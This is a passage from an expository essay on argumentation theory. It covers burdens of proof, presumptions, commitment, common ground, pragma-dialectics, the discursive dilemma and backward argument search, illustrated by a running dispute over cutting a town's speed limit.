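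Rescorla's reply works against the sceptic, but it leaves a practical problem. Egalitarianism requires a speaker to defend or withdraw a challenged claim. If Ana speaks at a public meeting, one person who keeps asking "why?" could oblige her to withdraw everything she has said, without giving a reason against any of it. She could still believe it all, but she would have no premises left to argue from. An egalitarian might answer that she can stop talking to that person, though this is close to admitting that some questions don't deserve an answer.

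### Showing instead of asserting

Bronner rejects an assumption that both camps usually make, that a speaker can defend an assertion only by making another one, which a challenger can question in turn. Suppose I say that my pocket watch is broken, and you ask why you should think so. I take out the visibly broken watch and show it to you. I have answered without asserting anything new, and you can't ask me to justify the watch, because a watch isn't true or false. What I show you only has to make my claim likely. For example, an empty jar and a trail of crumbs leading to Billy's room are a good answer to someone who doubts that Billy ate the cookies.

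Bronner finds a better example in a story that Rescorla tells. A man told the pianist Eduard Steuermann that he had written an essay proving that nobody can play twelve-tone music from memory. Steuermann replied that he did so himself, and the man, after some thought, called him a liar. Rescorla thinks that Steuermann then had the burden of proof and could presumably respond by playing a piece from memory. Bronner notes that this would discharge the burden without an assertion.

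Bronner sees no reason, other than to rescue the assumption, to think that Steuermann's performance would contain a silent assertion such as "I am now playing from memory". We often meet commitments by doing things. If I promise to return your umbrella, I keep the promise by returning it, and I needn't say anything more.

If Bronner is right, egalitarians can require an answer to every challenge without always facing an endless regress. The argument applies most clearly to things people can perceive. A mathematician can't avoid defending a premise by inviting the audience to "consider" it, and Bronner accepts that such an invitation may really be an assertion. Ana has a similar problem. She can show Ben the neighbouring town's records, but this settles only what is in them, and she can't show him the accidents that didn't happen.

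A challenger can also accept what he sees and ask why it is relevant. Showing him something else would only prompt the same question, so Bronner concedes that this second kind of regress remains.

### What philosophers do in print

Rhode argues for egalitarianism in a different way. If neither camp has a good argument, we can ask which policy better serves the purpose of the discussion. Rhode's first study of this, published in 2017, examined what philosophers are trying to do in their journal articles.

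The sample came from 22 journals in the top 25 of two reputation rankings. Rhode took the third article from each journal in every even-numbered year from 2006 to 2014, leaving out special issues, symposia, reviews, discussion notes, editorial material and satire. This gave 110 articles, which Rhode treated as contributions to longer dialogues with critics and reviewers.

To classify an article, Rhode worked out what each passage was for and then identified the part that all the others served. A summary of earlier work, for example, might only prepare the ground for an attack on somebody's theory. Rhode then compared this main part with seven types of dialogue distinguished by Douglas Walton and colleagues:

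| Type of dialogue | What participants try to do | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Get an opponent to adopt their claim | 105 |
| Inquiry | Prove or disprove a hypothesis | 3 |
| Deliberation | Agree on a course of action | 2 |
| Information-seeking | Acquire or give information | 0 |
| Discovery | Find the best explanation of something | 0 |
| Negotiation | Get the most out of a settlement | 0 |
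| Eristic | Attack an opponent verbally | 0 |

About 95 per cent of the articles therefore aimed at persuasion. Rhode classified 22 of the articles a second time and got the same results, but another reader might have classified them differently. Persuasion seems especially hard to tell apart from inquiry, because a philosopher who attacks a theory to find out whether it is true may write much the same article as one who wants to defeat its supporters.

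Rhode argues from this result that philosophers should, as a matter of prudence, defend any claim that someone questions. Supporting the claim may win over a reader who has questioned it, whereas insisting that it needs no defence is unlikely to.

Even if the figures are right, they don't show that egalitarianism is a duty. A shopkeeper who wants to sell a coat would be wise to answer every question about it, but breaks no rule by declining. Rhode accepts this limit and claims only to give advice. The advice also supports only half of the egalitarian rule, because giving reasons may help to persuade a reader, but withdrawing a claim when the reasons run out won't persuade anyone of it.

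Rhode also compares only two responses, supporting the claim and insisting that it needs no support. A speaker can also ask why the other person doubts it, which may be the quickest way to find a reason that will persuade them. And Rhode doesn't extend the advice beyond analytic philosophy, since the sample included no casual conversations, which are probably the kind Ana and Ben have.

### When Ben should ask

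We can also ask which of Ana's claims Ben should challenge. Walton and Godden (2006), in *Alternatives to suspicion and trust as conditions for challenge in argumentative dialogue*, compare two rules for this stated by Scott Jacobs and add one of their own.

Under the *suspicion* rule, Ben should challenge any claim that he hasn't accepted and that doesn't follow logically from what he has. He would have to challenge Ana's claim that injuries fell in the neighbouring town, simply because it is news to him. Jacobs objects that people who followed this rule could never learn anything new from each other, and could only discover agreements already implicit in what they thought. Walton and Godden add that the standard is too high, because hardly any of our existing beliefs follow logically from others.

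Jacobs prefers the *trust* rule, under which Ben should challenge only claims that contradict, directly or indirectly, something he has accepted. Ben has no view about injuries in the neighbouring town, so he should accept Ana's figures. But suppose he still trusts the council and thinks the limit should stay at 50. If Ana then says that what happened there would happen here, he should challenge that claim, because together with the figures and her second premise it would commit him to cutting the limit.

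Walton and Godden object that the trust rule favours whoever speaks first. Suppose Ben's sister told him yesterday that injuries in the neighbouring town had *risen*. Under the rule, he should have accepted this because he had no opinion then, and he should challenge Ana today. If he had met Ana first, he should have accepted her figures and challenged his sister, even though the order in which they spoke has nothing to do with who is right.

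Their own *danger* rule is to challenge a claim only if it looks as though someone could later use it to attack your position. They imagine a debate about world peace in which one side favours being prepared for war. That side can safely grant that physics is an objective discipline, but should be careful about granting that all war is "militaristic", since the word has a bad sense. By this rule Ben should challenge the injury figures, because he can see how Ana could use them against him, but he needn't challenge her remark that the neighbouring town has a market on Tuesdays.

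The danger rule is more realistic than the other two, but it is meant for defending a position. If Ben wants to find out whether a lower limit prevents injuries, he most needs to take seriously the figures that threaten his view. The rule also gives him little guidance if he has no view to protect. Walton and Godden don't expect one rule to suit every conversation. They note that people reasonably demand less from an expert they consider objective than from someone trying to sell them a car.

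### Presumptions

A claim can also have an advantage because of its standing in the discussion. A *presumption* is a claim that stands until someone gives a good enough reason against it. Richard Whately, writing in 1828, distinguished having a presumption in your favour from having the more probable view. He compared having a presumption to already occupying ground that the other side has to drive you off.

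Bodlović (2020), in *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations*, distinguishes two kinds of presumption. We accept a *cognitive* presumption, such as the claim that the Earth is round, because it is the most plausible candidate for the truth. We accept a *practical* presumption, such as a defendant's innocence, because we have to act before we can be certain and want to avoid the worse mistake. Bodlović argues that someone who rejects a practical presumption has to argue against it with reasons that meet the standard of the discussion, while someone who rejects a cognitive presumption only has to explain why they doubt it.

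Deciding which claims are presumptions is harder. A popular slogan says "she who asserts must prove", but Bodlović shows that this could put the burden of proof on whoever speaks first, whoever says something controversial, or whoever makes a positive claim. Ana does all three when she proposes to cut the limit, so she has to make a case whichever reading is right. In other conversations the three readings conflict.

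Sometimes it is better for whoever can settle the matter most easily to provide the proof. In Bodlović's example, David tells Luke that it is Luke's turn to buy the drinks because David paid for the last round. Luke disagrees, and he has the receipt in his pocket. David spoke first and made the controversial claim, but the dispute will end sooner if Luke shows the receipt.

Philosophers have had trouble finding a general rule for who bears the burden of proof. Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, considers rules that assign the burden by the form of a claim, by how strongly people believe it, or by the consequences, and concludes that none of them helps.

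### What the challenger owes

Even if Ana has to answer Ben, he may have duties too. *The burden of criticism* (van Laar and Krabbe, 2011) describes an exchange in which Bruce says that there is nothing living in a particular test tube because the tube contains no phosphorus. Wilma asks whether he is sure, and he asks why she doubts it. He still has to defend his claim, but his question isn't an evasion, because he could learn from her answer what kind of defence she needs. If she suspects that another test would find phosphorus, he can run it or explain why it is unnecessary.

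Van Laar and Krabbe think the challenger's duties depend on what has been challenged. In their sense, presumptions include claims that both sides accepted at the start and claims that anyone in that setting takes for granted, such as the existence of God when a vicar is preaching. A person can withdraw from a presumption, but owes an account of why. Applied to Ana and Ben, their rules are:

| Ana's question | If Ben has challenged an ordinary claim | If Ben has challenged a presumption |
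|---|---|---|
| "What makes you doubt it?" | She may ask, but he needn't answer | She may ask, and he must answer |
| "Why do you think it's false?" | She may ask only if he has denied it, and then he must answer | She may ask only if he has denied it, and then he must answer |
| "What entitles you to challenge that?" | She may not ask | She may ask, and he must answer |

Ana can't demand that Ben prove the injury figures wrong if he only doubts them, but if he doubts that car accidents injure people, which they have both taken for granted, he has to explain his doubt. Although Rescorla is an egalitarian, he accepts something similar. In his view, someone who challenges a speaker's claim to have a physical body doesn't have to prove the opposite, but does have to explain their position so that the speaker can look for premises they both accept.

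Van Laar and Krabbe add that Ben should say what makes him doubt the figures even when he isn't obliged to, because it gives him and Ana a better chance of resolving their disagreement. Marcelo Dascal, commenting on their paper, replies that whether Ben should do so depends on what people want from an argument. If Ben wants to find out whether the limit should change, he has good reason to tell Ana what would convince him, but if he only wants to win, telling her would help her defeat him.

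## What counts as agreement on a premise

Ana can stop defending a premise once Ben accepts it. He hasn't objected to her second premise, that fewer serious injuries are worth a minute's delay. He might believe it, he might have nodded only to be polite, or he might have let it pass because he was thinking about the first premise. People call all of these acceptance, but they don't give Ana equally good reason to rely on the premise.

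Popa (2024), in *Convincing in Pragma-Dialectics*, finds several meanings of "accept" within a single theory of argument. Accepting a premise can mean already holding it, or adding it to one's views when someone puts it forward. If Ben adopts Ana's premise because she seems trustworthy, he accepts it without having held it before. Accepting a premise can also mean recognising that the speaker is offering it as a reason. Calling a claim "acceptable" may mean only that someone could accept it.

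### Believing a premise and being held to it

If Ben really believes that fewer injuries are worth the delay, Ana only needs to convince him of her first premise and show him that her conclusion follows. He will have to accept it or give up something else he believes. But she can't inspect his beliefs, and he can change his mind without telling her.

In 1970 the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed keeping a "commitment store" for each speaker, a running record of the claims they have taken on, whether or not they believe them. *The Normative Structure Of Adjudicative Dialogue* (1998) explains commitment as a duty to defend a claim if someone properly challenges it. People are committed to whatever they have asserted and not withdrawn, and to some of what follows from it. For example, someone who says that Fido is a dog is also committed to the claim that Fido is a mammal.

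Suppose Ben says at a public meeting, mainly because his neighbours are listening, that safety matters more than a minute's delay. Ana can now insist that he defend this, take it back or accept its consequences, but she can't conclude that he will support her in a secret ballot. If he silently changes his mind, he remains committed until he openly withdraws what he said.

In a 1995 book on commitment, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe separate assertions from *concessions*. A person who concedes a claim lets the other side use it but doesn't undertake to defend it. Ben asserted that safety matters more than delay, so if another neighbour asks him why, he can't reply that he was only letting Ana have the point. Walton and Krabbe also allow for commitments that a person has never voiced and may not know about. If Ben always slows down past the school, that suggests he already puts safety before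 speed, but Ana should get him to say so before she relies on it.

### Taking things for granted together

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker calls what people take for granted together in a conversation their *common ground*. A claim belongs to the common ground if everyone accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that the others accept it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Accepting a claim in this sense means treating it as true for now, which people can do even if they think it is false. For example, a shop assistant might take Ben's nephew for his son, and Ben might not bother to correct her. She can ask what size shoes his son wears, and the conversation still works. But if she asked Ben to sign a form as the boy's father, he would have to correct her.

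Common ground lets Ana leave a premise unstated, but it doesn't show that Ben believes the premise or would grant it in a conversation where more depended on it.

Two people can also share a belief that isn't common ground. Suppose Ana and Ben each know that the council's treasurer is about to resign, and each thinks the other doesn't know. Neither can argue from this fact without mentioning it first. *The Normative Structure Of Adjudicative Dialogue* uses "common ground" more loosely, for the overlap between two people's beliefs. In that sense, the resignation would be common ground even though neither Ana nor Ben realizes that the other knows about it.

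The 1998 paper also uses common ground to decide who has to argue. If a claim is reasonably likely given the information both people have, the challenger must offer a reason against it. Otherwise, the proponent must support it. If they disagree about how likely the claim is, they should each give their reasons. Often one of them turns out to know something the other doesn't.

### Concessions, silence and shared words

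A concession "for the sake of argument" gives Ana less than an ordinary concession. If Ben says, "Suppose injuries would fall by half; the town still can't afford the signs," he grants the fall only to make a point about money. Ana can use it to show what would follow if injuries fell, but she can't report that he agrees they would. He can drop the supposition as soon as he has made his point.

Silence is even weaker evidence that Ben agrees. He may say nothing because he agrees, because he didn't hear, or because he is saving his objection for later. If he follows Walton and Godden's rule of challenging only claims that could hurt his position, his silence shows only that he hasn't yet seen how the premise could hurt it. Ana can reasonably carry on, and some formal systems treat an unchallenged premise as accepted for the time being. But if a lot depends on the premise, she should ask him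 whether he accepts it.

People can also agree on a sentence and mean different things by it. Suppose "serious injury" in the accident reports includes a broken wrist, but Ben is thinking of people who never walk again. The reports may support Ana's claim that serious injuries would fall, and Ben may sincerely agree that preventing serious injuries is worth a minute's delay. Her conclusion still doesn't follow from what he has accepted, because he hasn't agreed that preventing broken wrists is worth the delay. The difference will probably go unnoticed until somebody describes a particular accident, so Ana could check by asking Ben whether he counts a broken wrist as serious.

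### Settling the premises first

Two people could try to establish what each of them accepts before they argue, rather than find out halfway through. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst made this part of *pragma-dialectics*, their theory of how an ideal discussion resolves a disagreement. The parties state their disagreement, agree on their starting points in the *opening stage*, argue, and then decide what the outcome was.

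Krabbe (2006), in *On How To Get Beyond The Opening Stage*, lists the tasks of this stage. The parties have to decide whether to argue or do something else, such as bargain or draw lots. They choose the rules and decide who will defend what. They also agree on a system of logic, the types of argument they will allow, the premises they accept, and ways to check any further premises.

In Krabbe's example, Polonius wants to convince his daughter Ophelia that dolphins are astoundingly intelligent, but she first makes him go through the list of premises they both accept. They agree that scientific journals are good authorities (Ophelia adds the Bible) and that any species that uses proper names must be astoundingly intelligent. Polonius then argues that dolphins use proper names. Ophelia asks how he knows, and when he cites a journal, she stops him. Her doubt has started a new dispute, so they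 must return to the opening stage before he continues.

In pragma-dialectics, if Ben doubts a premise that Ana has used, they can follow the *intersubjective identification procedure* and check whether the premise is on the list of claims they both accepted. If it is, Ben has to drop his doubt. If it isn't, they can test it in a way they agreed on earlier, such as consulting a reference work or making an observation together. Garssen and van Laar (2010), in *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges*, explain that the theory deals with public statements and the commitments they create. On their account, Ben could list a premise he privately doubts, and Ana could still hold him to it. Huss (2005), in *Useful Argumentation*, instead takes the list to contain what both parties believe.

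Nobody knows in advance which premises an argument will need, so the list drawn up in the opening stage may never be complete. And if Ana and Ben disagree about whether a premise belongs on the list and argue about it, their new argument needs its own opening stage, in which they may disagree again. The regress would then begin before the main argument did. Krabbe suggests that in the opening stage the parties should only make offers and accept or reject them, without arguing, and that they can leave many premises until someone needs them. This seems sensible and is closer to what people actually do.

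Krabbe also worries that if the parties do finish the list, they will have more or less determined whether Ana can prove her claim before she starts to argue. Popa turns this into a dilemma. If Ana uses only premises Ben has already accepted, she is just reminding him of what he agreed to. If she uses others, she comes close to what van Eemeren and Grootendorst call begging the question, which is using a premise she should know he hasn't accepted.

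Both halves of the dilemma seem answerable. An argument from accepted premises can do more than remind people of what they already accept, since people who accept Euclid's axioms can still be surprised by Pythagoras's theorem. And begging the question usually means using a premise that the other person could accept only by already accepting the conclusion. They may be able to accept a new premise about accident records without doing so.

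Popa's own solution is for the two sides to agree on a test without first agreeing on its result. Mary thinks a party is a great success, and John doesn't, because he believes only nine people have come. They agree that ten guests would make it a success, walk round the house together and count more than ten. John gives up his view because of what he has seen. He could still object that family members aren't guests, and they would then have to agree on who is a guest before counting again. Ana and Ben could measure speeds on a road where the limit has fallen, but they would first need to agree that slower traffic means fewer injuries.

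### Taking a concession back

Suppose Ben grants the neighbouring town's figures, then sees where Ana's argument is heading and says that he no longer accepts them. In an ideal pragma-dialectical discussion he can't withdraw his agreement, because a premise on the list stays there until the discussion ends. Garssen and van Laar add that the parties can still make the premise the subject of a separate discussion.

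Krabbe argued in a 2001 paper on retraction that people in a discussion need some freedom to take things back, but not too much. If Ben could withdraw anything at any time, Ana might never finish an argument. But if nobody could take anything back, no discussion could succeed, because success requires either Ben to give up his doubt or Ana to give up her claim. Walton and Krabbe therefore describe stricter and more permissive kinds of discussion, with formal rules for what people may withdraw in each.

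It seems fair for Ben to withdraw his concession if he has learned that the town changed how it counts injuries. It also seems fair if he granted the figures without seeing that they led to Ana's conclusion, and finds that conclusion harder to believe than the claim that the figures are wrong. But if he has used the same figures to praise the neighbouring town's police, he should withdraw that argument too. And if Ana left out other evidence because he had granted the figures, he should let her use it now.

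### Agreeing on something false

Even a sincere and lasting agreement can be mistaken. In 1992 the philosophers John Biro and Harvey Siegel imagined two people who both think that the most handsome candidate should win an election. They disagree about which candidate that is, discuss it under the pragma-dialectical rules, and agree to vote for C. They have resolved their dispute, but Biro and Siegel call the result irrational because the two voters had no good reason to choose a candidate by looks.

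James Freeman's 2005 book *Acceptable Premises* offers a test that doesn't depend on agreement. In Garssen and van Laar's summary, a premise is acceptable when there is a presumption in its favour, which depends largely on whether the belief came from a reliable way of finding out the truth, working properly in suitable conditions, and whether there is any good reason against it. The belief of the woman who saw her neighbour's accident from her kitchen window would probably pass, even though the owner of the car doesn't accept it. Both voters accept the belief about handsome candidates, but it would probably fail.

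Garssen and van Laar reply that people need argument most when they don't agree on how to tell what is true. Against the view that only justified premises will do, they ask who decides which premises are justified. They leave that decision to the sciences and to the people arguing. The theory of argument, in their view, should explain how to reason well from whatever the parties accept. They don't think this makes the theory relativist, since the rules of discussion are the same for everyone. They would even let the two voters go ahead with their argument, because good looks might turn out to be a sign of political strength.

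Siegel and Biro (2010), in *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma*, think this reply concedes their objection. If a discussion can obey all the rules and still end in a conclusion that nobody has good reason to believe, the rules don't separate good arguments from bad. They add that criticism depends on good reasons too. Someone who says that Amsterdam is the most crowded city in Europe has a problem if it turns out to have the lowest population density, but not if it has beautiful canals, because only the density would be a reason to think the claim false.

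Huss defends agreement differently, as the only standard people can use while arguing. Honest people already think their premises and inferences are justified, so telling them to use only justified ones doesn't help. Huss imagines gamblers who all think the last ten rolls of the dice affect the next one. If an outsider tells them this is a fallacy and they can't see why, they will carry on as before. If they do see why, they will stop agreeing on the inference, so the standard of agreement will also rule it out. But Huss seems to underrate the advice to use only justified premises, because someone who is sure of a premise may still look it up when told to check, and find that it is wrong.

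Pragma-dialecticians don't think agreement settles everything either. In *A Reaction to Critique from the Epistemological Sidelines*, Garssen (2023) says that two parties who both overlook a faulty inference reach only a "quasi-resolution", which someone usually discovers afterwards or from outside the discussion. It is then hard to see why a shared false premise doesn't spoil the result too. Garssen answers that no theory of argument has criteria for *infallibly* identifying true or justified beliefs. But Siegel and Biro never asked for infallible criteria. In their example, people who watched the 2010 World Cup final, read about it and heard others discuss it are justified in believing that Spain beat the Netherlands, though all these sources could just possibly have misled them.

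Much of this dispute comes from the two sides measuring different things. Garssen says that a discussion tests whether a claim is *tenable*, meaning that it survives criticism, which doesn't make it justified. Siegel wants to know how well the reasons support the claim, regardless of who accepts them. In *Arguing About Arguing with Arguments* (2024), he asks why anyone should care whether a claim is tenable if its tenability gives them no reason to believe it.

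Ana can learn from Ben's agreement whether she has met his objections, which she needs to know if she wants to persuade him. His agreement is also some evidence for her claim if he knows a lot about traffic and has looked hard for mistakes, but it is hardly any if he shares her errors. Agreement can therefore end the dialectical regress without ending the epistemic one.

### Agreeing on the conclusion alone

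People can also agree on what to do without accepting the same premises. Suppose another neighbour, Carla, wants the lower limit because it would make the road quieter, and doesn't believe it would prevent injuries. She and Ana can vote for the same proposal without settling that question. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an *incompletely theorized agreement*. In one of his examples, people agree to protect endangered species for different reasons. Some may think that humans have duties to other species, and others that the species might one day be useful. Sunstein thinks such agreements let people with deep differences make decisions together without having to settle questions they may never agree on.

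The philosopher Jacques Maritain told a story from the preparations for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. When someone was astonished that people with fiercely opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, those people replied that they did agree, as long as nobody asked them why. Maritain thought the argument would begin when they were asked why.

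People who agree in this way can act on the conclusion, but they can't assume that they will agree about the next case. Ana and Carla might disagree about speed bumps, which slow traffic but make lorries rattle, because Ana's reason supports the bumps and Carla's counts against them. The declaration left room for similar disputes, since it gives everyone a right to life without mentioning the death penalty.

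The American political philosopher John Rawls hoped that citizens with different religious and moral views could support the same basic principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own view. He called this an *overlapping consensus*. One citizen may support religious freedom because she thinks faith is worthless unless people choose it, and another because he values personal independence. Rawls contrasted this with a truce, which each side keeps only while it is too weak to win. In an overlapping consensus, citizens would go on supporting the principles even if their own group became powerful enough to ignore them.

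Principles that people reach in this way can serve as shared premises. The two citizens could both argue from religious freedom against a law that closes a mosque, and neither would need to accept the other's reason for valuing that freedom. They might still disagree about whether a religious school may choose its pupils by faith, because they may differ over what the principle protects.

### When a group accepts the premises and rejects the conclusion

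A group can also have the opposite problem, where a majority accepts each premise of a valid argument but a majority rejects its conclusion. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to cases like this in courts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer money. By law, the builder must pay if and only if there was a valid contract and the builder did something it forbade.

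| | Was the contract valid? | Did the builder do what it forbade? | Must the builder pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict the law that all three judges accept. If the court votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion from them, the builder has to pay, although two judges think otherwise. If it votes only on the conclusion, the builder doesn't have to pay, but the court will struggle to explain why, because Judges 2 and 3 agree on the outcome for different reasons and a majority rejects each one.

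Each judge can answer the two questions about the premises in four ways, so three judges can produce 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, combinations. The problem arises in six of them, when one judge says yes to both questions and each of the others says yes to a different one. It can be worse with three premises, because if each judge rejects a different premise, a majority of two to one accepts every premise but nobody accepts the conclusion.

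A better voting rule won't remove the problem entirely. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can meet a short set of reasonable-looking conditions and always give consistent answers to a set of connected questions like these. The conditions are that the rule works for any consistent views the members may hold, gives every member equal weight, treats every question the same way, and answers all of them. Voting only on the premises avoids contradictions by treating the conclusion differently from the premises.

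Large majorities make the conflict less likely, and can rule it out. Suppose Ana takes her argument to a council of 20 members. If 16 accept each of her two premises, four reject each one, so at most eight reject one or both, and at least 12 accept both. But if only 11 accept each premise, as few as two might accept both. Ana would learn more by asking how many councillors accept both premises than by counting the votes for each.

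## Building an argument back from what the other side accepts

Ben won't question a premise he accepts, so Ana can start with her conclusion and look for premises that support it and that he already accepts, even if they aren't what convinced her. If he doubts a premise, she can look for something else he accepts to support that premise. Plato and Aristotle both described versions of this method in the fourth century BC.

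### Plato and Aristotle

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates defines shape as the one thing that always accompanies colour. Meno calls this silly and asks what Socrates would tell someone who didn't know what colour was. Socrates says he would stand by his answer and invite a quarrelsome questioner to refute it. But he says that friends having a discussion should give answers that are true and also use points the other person admits to knowing. He therefore gets Meno to agree that he calls something an "end" or a "limit", and from there defines shape as the limit of a solid.

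Plato's *Phaedo* explains what to do when someone challenges the starting point of an argument. Socrates wants to prove that the soul is immortal, and he assumes that there are such things as beauty itself and goodness itself. His friend Cebes grants this at once. Socrates says that if anyone challenged the assumption, its defender should first check whether its consequences agree with one another. The defender should then support it with a "higher" assumption, whichever seems best, and continue until reaching "something sufficient".

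Plato doesn't explain what would make an assumption sufficient. It might have to need no support, or it might just have to be one that nobody present doubts. Later Socrates tells his friends to examine their first assumptions more closely even if they trust them, so he doesn't seem to think that Cebes's agreement settled the matter.

Socrates also warns against mixing up a starting point with what follows from it, as he says professional debaters do. Ana would make this mistake if Ben asked whether injuries really fell in the neighbouring town and she replied by describing how much safer their own road would be.

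In the *Topics*, Aristotle calls reasoning "dialectical" if it starts from *endoxa*, the opinions accepted by everyone, by most people, or by the wise. *The Nature And Purpose Of Dialectic* (2010) recommends translating the word as "reputable opinions", because it doesn't cover every popular view. Aristotle thinks that collecting these opinions lets us argue with people from their own convictions.

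A particular person may not grant a reputable opinion. Ana can ask Ben what he accepts, and his answer matters more to her than what most people think. Aristotle partly allows for this. He says that if the view under discussion is held only by the answerer, the answerer's own judgement decides what to grant, and that someone defending another person's view should answer as that person would. If the answerer denies a premise the questioner needs, Aristotle has the questioner argue for that premise next.

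### Searching backwards

Put together, these instructions amount to a search that Ana can do on paper:

1. Write down the conclusion.
2. Find premises that would together support it.
3. Mark each premise as accepted or doubted by the challenger.
4. Treat each doubted premise as a new conclusion, and go back to step 2.
5. If no argument for a doubted premise works, drop the argument that needed it and look for another argument for the same conclusion.

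A claim is *secured* if the challenger accepts it or if at least one argument for it has only secured premises. The search succeeds when the original conclusion is secured. Every premise of an argument must be secured, because the premises support the conclusion only together. One such argument is enough, because each argument supports the conclusion separately.

Ana has a much better chance of persuading Ben if she divides her premises among separate arguments than if she relies on one argument that needs them all. Suppose she has six premises and Ben has an even chance of accepting each one, whatever he thinks of the others. A single argument that needs all six succeeds one time in 64. If the six premises form three separate arguments of two premises each, each argument succeeds one time in four, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58 per cent. The advantage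 shrinks if the arguments share a premise, because Ben can then block several of them by rejecting that premise.

Starting with the premise that the challenger is most likely to refuse usually saves time. If Ben will never accept that the two towns are alike, Ana needn't prove what happened in the other town. If that line of argument fails, she has lost one argument, but Ben hasn't shown that her claim is false.

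*The Normative Structure Of Adjudicative Dialogue* describes live discussion as a similar tree. A challenge opens a branch and a concession or withdrawal closes it, after which the two people return to the larger question with more common ground. They have to remember which branch they are on and which claims depend on it. This is harder than it sounds, so it helps to write the tree down.

### The speed limit as a tree

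Suppose the road is a little over a kilometre long, so that driving it at 30 km/h takes about a minute longer than at 50. About 6,000 cars use it each day. Ana has found the police accident record, and her tree looks like this:

- The town should cut the limit. *Doubted.*
  - Argument from safety:
    - The cut would reduce serious injuries. *Doubted.*
      - Argument from the neighbouring town:
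        - Serious injuries fell there after the same cut. *Accepted.*
        - The same would happen here. *Doubted, and Ana has no further argument.*
      - Argument from their own road:
        - Cars seriously injured six people on foot here in the past five years. *Accepted.*
        - Drivers would slow down if the limit fell. *Doubted.*
          - Drivers slowed down in the next street when its limit fell last year. *Accepted.*
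          - Drivers here would react in the same way. *Accepted.*
        - Slower cars injure people less seriously. *Accepted.*
    - Fewer serious injuries are worth a minute's delay. *Doubted.*
      - The cut would cost each driver only about a minute. *Accepted.*
      - Small delays never outweigh a serious injury, however many people they affect. *Rejected.*
  - Argument from council policy:
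    - The council's policy is to set a limit of 30 on any road with five or more serious injuries in five years. *Accepted.*
    - This road has had six. *Accepted.*
    - The council should follow its policy. *Accepted.*

Ana first argues from the neighbouring town. Ben accepts its records, but he knows that the town put in speed bumps in the same year, and she can't show that the new limit would have worked without them. She goes back one step and argues from their own road instead. They both accept the police record. Ben doubts that drivers would slow down, so she shows him the speeds the council measured in the next street before and after its limit fell. He thinks the same drivers would behave the same way here, and accepts that lowering the limit would reduce injuries.

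But reading the record changes his mind about her other premise. Five of the six serious injuries were broken bones, whereas he had been thinking of people who never walk again. He works out that 6,000 delays of a minute come to 100 hours a day, or 182,500 hours in five years. Even if the cut prevented three of the six injuries, drivers would lose about 61,000 hours, or almost seven years, for each injury prevented.

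Ana replies that each driver loses a minute and nobody loses seven years. She thinks no number of lost minutes could justify breaking someone's leg, while Ben thinks that small losses add up. The accident record can't settle this, because they agree about what it shows and disagree about how to weigh it. Ana has no other premise from which to defend her view, so she drops the argument from safety.

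She has one more argument for the cut. Ben trusts the council and thinks it should follow its own policies. It last rejected the cut when the five-year count was four, but the count is now six. Ben accepts each of these premises, so the search has succeeded, at least in theory, without settling whether lost minutes add up.

### Searching from both sides

So far only Ana has searched, and only for reasons to cut the limit. In *double crux*, two people search together for a claim that could change either person's mind. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches the method at its workshops on reasoning.

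A claim is a *crux* for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. In CFAR's example, one person believes schools should require uniforms and another doesn't. The first thinks uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes, and the second thinks this is nonsense. The claim about judging is a double crux if the first person would stop supporting the requirement on learning that uniforms don't have this effect, and the second would support it on learning that they do.

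Sabien, in *Double Crux*, gives five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as one person thinking a claim 60 per cent likely and the other 90 per cent.
2. Make it specific. Define the terms, choose a particular case, and where possible discuss what to do instead of what is better in general.
3. Look for cruxes. Each person lists their own before comparing lists, or they suggest claims to each other and say what would change their minds.
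4. Imagine that the answer to the proposed crux is known, and check whether it would really change what you think.
5. Repeat, since the crux may itself need a more basic one.

The second step can end a dispute on its own, or reveal one that nobody had noticed. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked for the CIA in the 1950s. His analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he found that they had meant anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

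Sabien counts the method as successful once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they haven't settled the crux. In the uniforms example, A is "schools should require uniforms" and B is the claim about rich and poor pupils. The person who doubts A accepts "if B, then A", so an argument for B would be enough to persuade them. The person who believes A accepts "if not B, then not A", so an argument against B would be enough to change their mind. Searching backward from A and from its opposite has led to the same disputed claim. This is useful only if B is easier to investigate than A, which is why CFAR prefers cruxes that are concrete and testable.

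CFAR lists four preconditions for the method. Both people have to be able to think they might be wrong, and to assume the other came to their view for understandable reasons. They also have to be curious and believe that a well-defined question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it. One person can try the method on someone who has never heard of it, but CFAR warns that an invitation to discuss "underlying reasons" will sound like a trap to someone who is already angry. People who are trying to win have good reason to hide their cruxes, because a crux is what an opponent wants to attack.

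Ana and Ben meet these conditions well enough, but they may not have a double crux. Ana would stop supporting the cut if she learned that it wouldn't reduce injuries, so that claim is a crux for her. Ben already believes it would reduce them and still isn't persuaded. His crux is whether the delays outweigh the injuries. That might be a crux for Ana too, but they can't look up the answer, and people who doubt that questions of value have true answers may not think the method applies to it.

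Some people have no single crux. CFAR mentions someone with eight reasons for a view, any five of which would be enough. Refuting one leaves seven, so the person is right not to change their mind until someone refutes four. CFAR advises saying that there is no single crux and carrying on in whatever way seems best.

The method also relies heavily on what the two people already know. A reader commenting on Sabien's text describes a discussion with people who practised double crux. The question was much like whether a surgeon was cutting a patient correctly, and none of them knew any medicine. They searched their own beliefs for a crux when they should have opened a textbook. Sabien does mention learning from research and experiments, but the objection seems fair, because a shared crux is only as good as the two people's understanding of the subject. Sabien also says the method had not been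 formally studied when the text appeared.

### When the other side sees where a premise leads

When he and Ana were talking about parking, Ben agreed that the council should follow its policies. When Ana applies this to the speed limit, he says that policies have exceptions.

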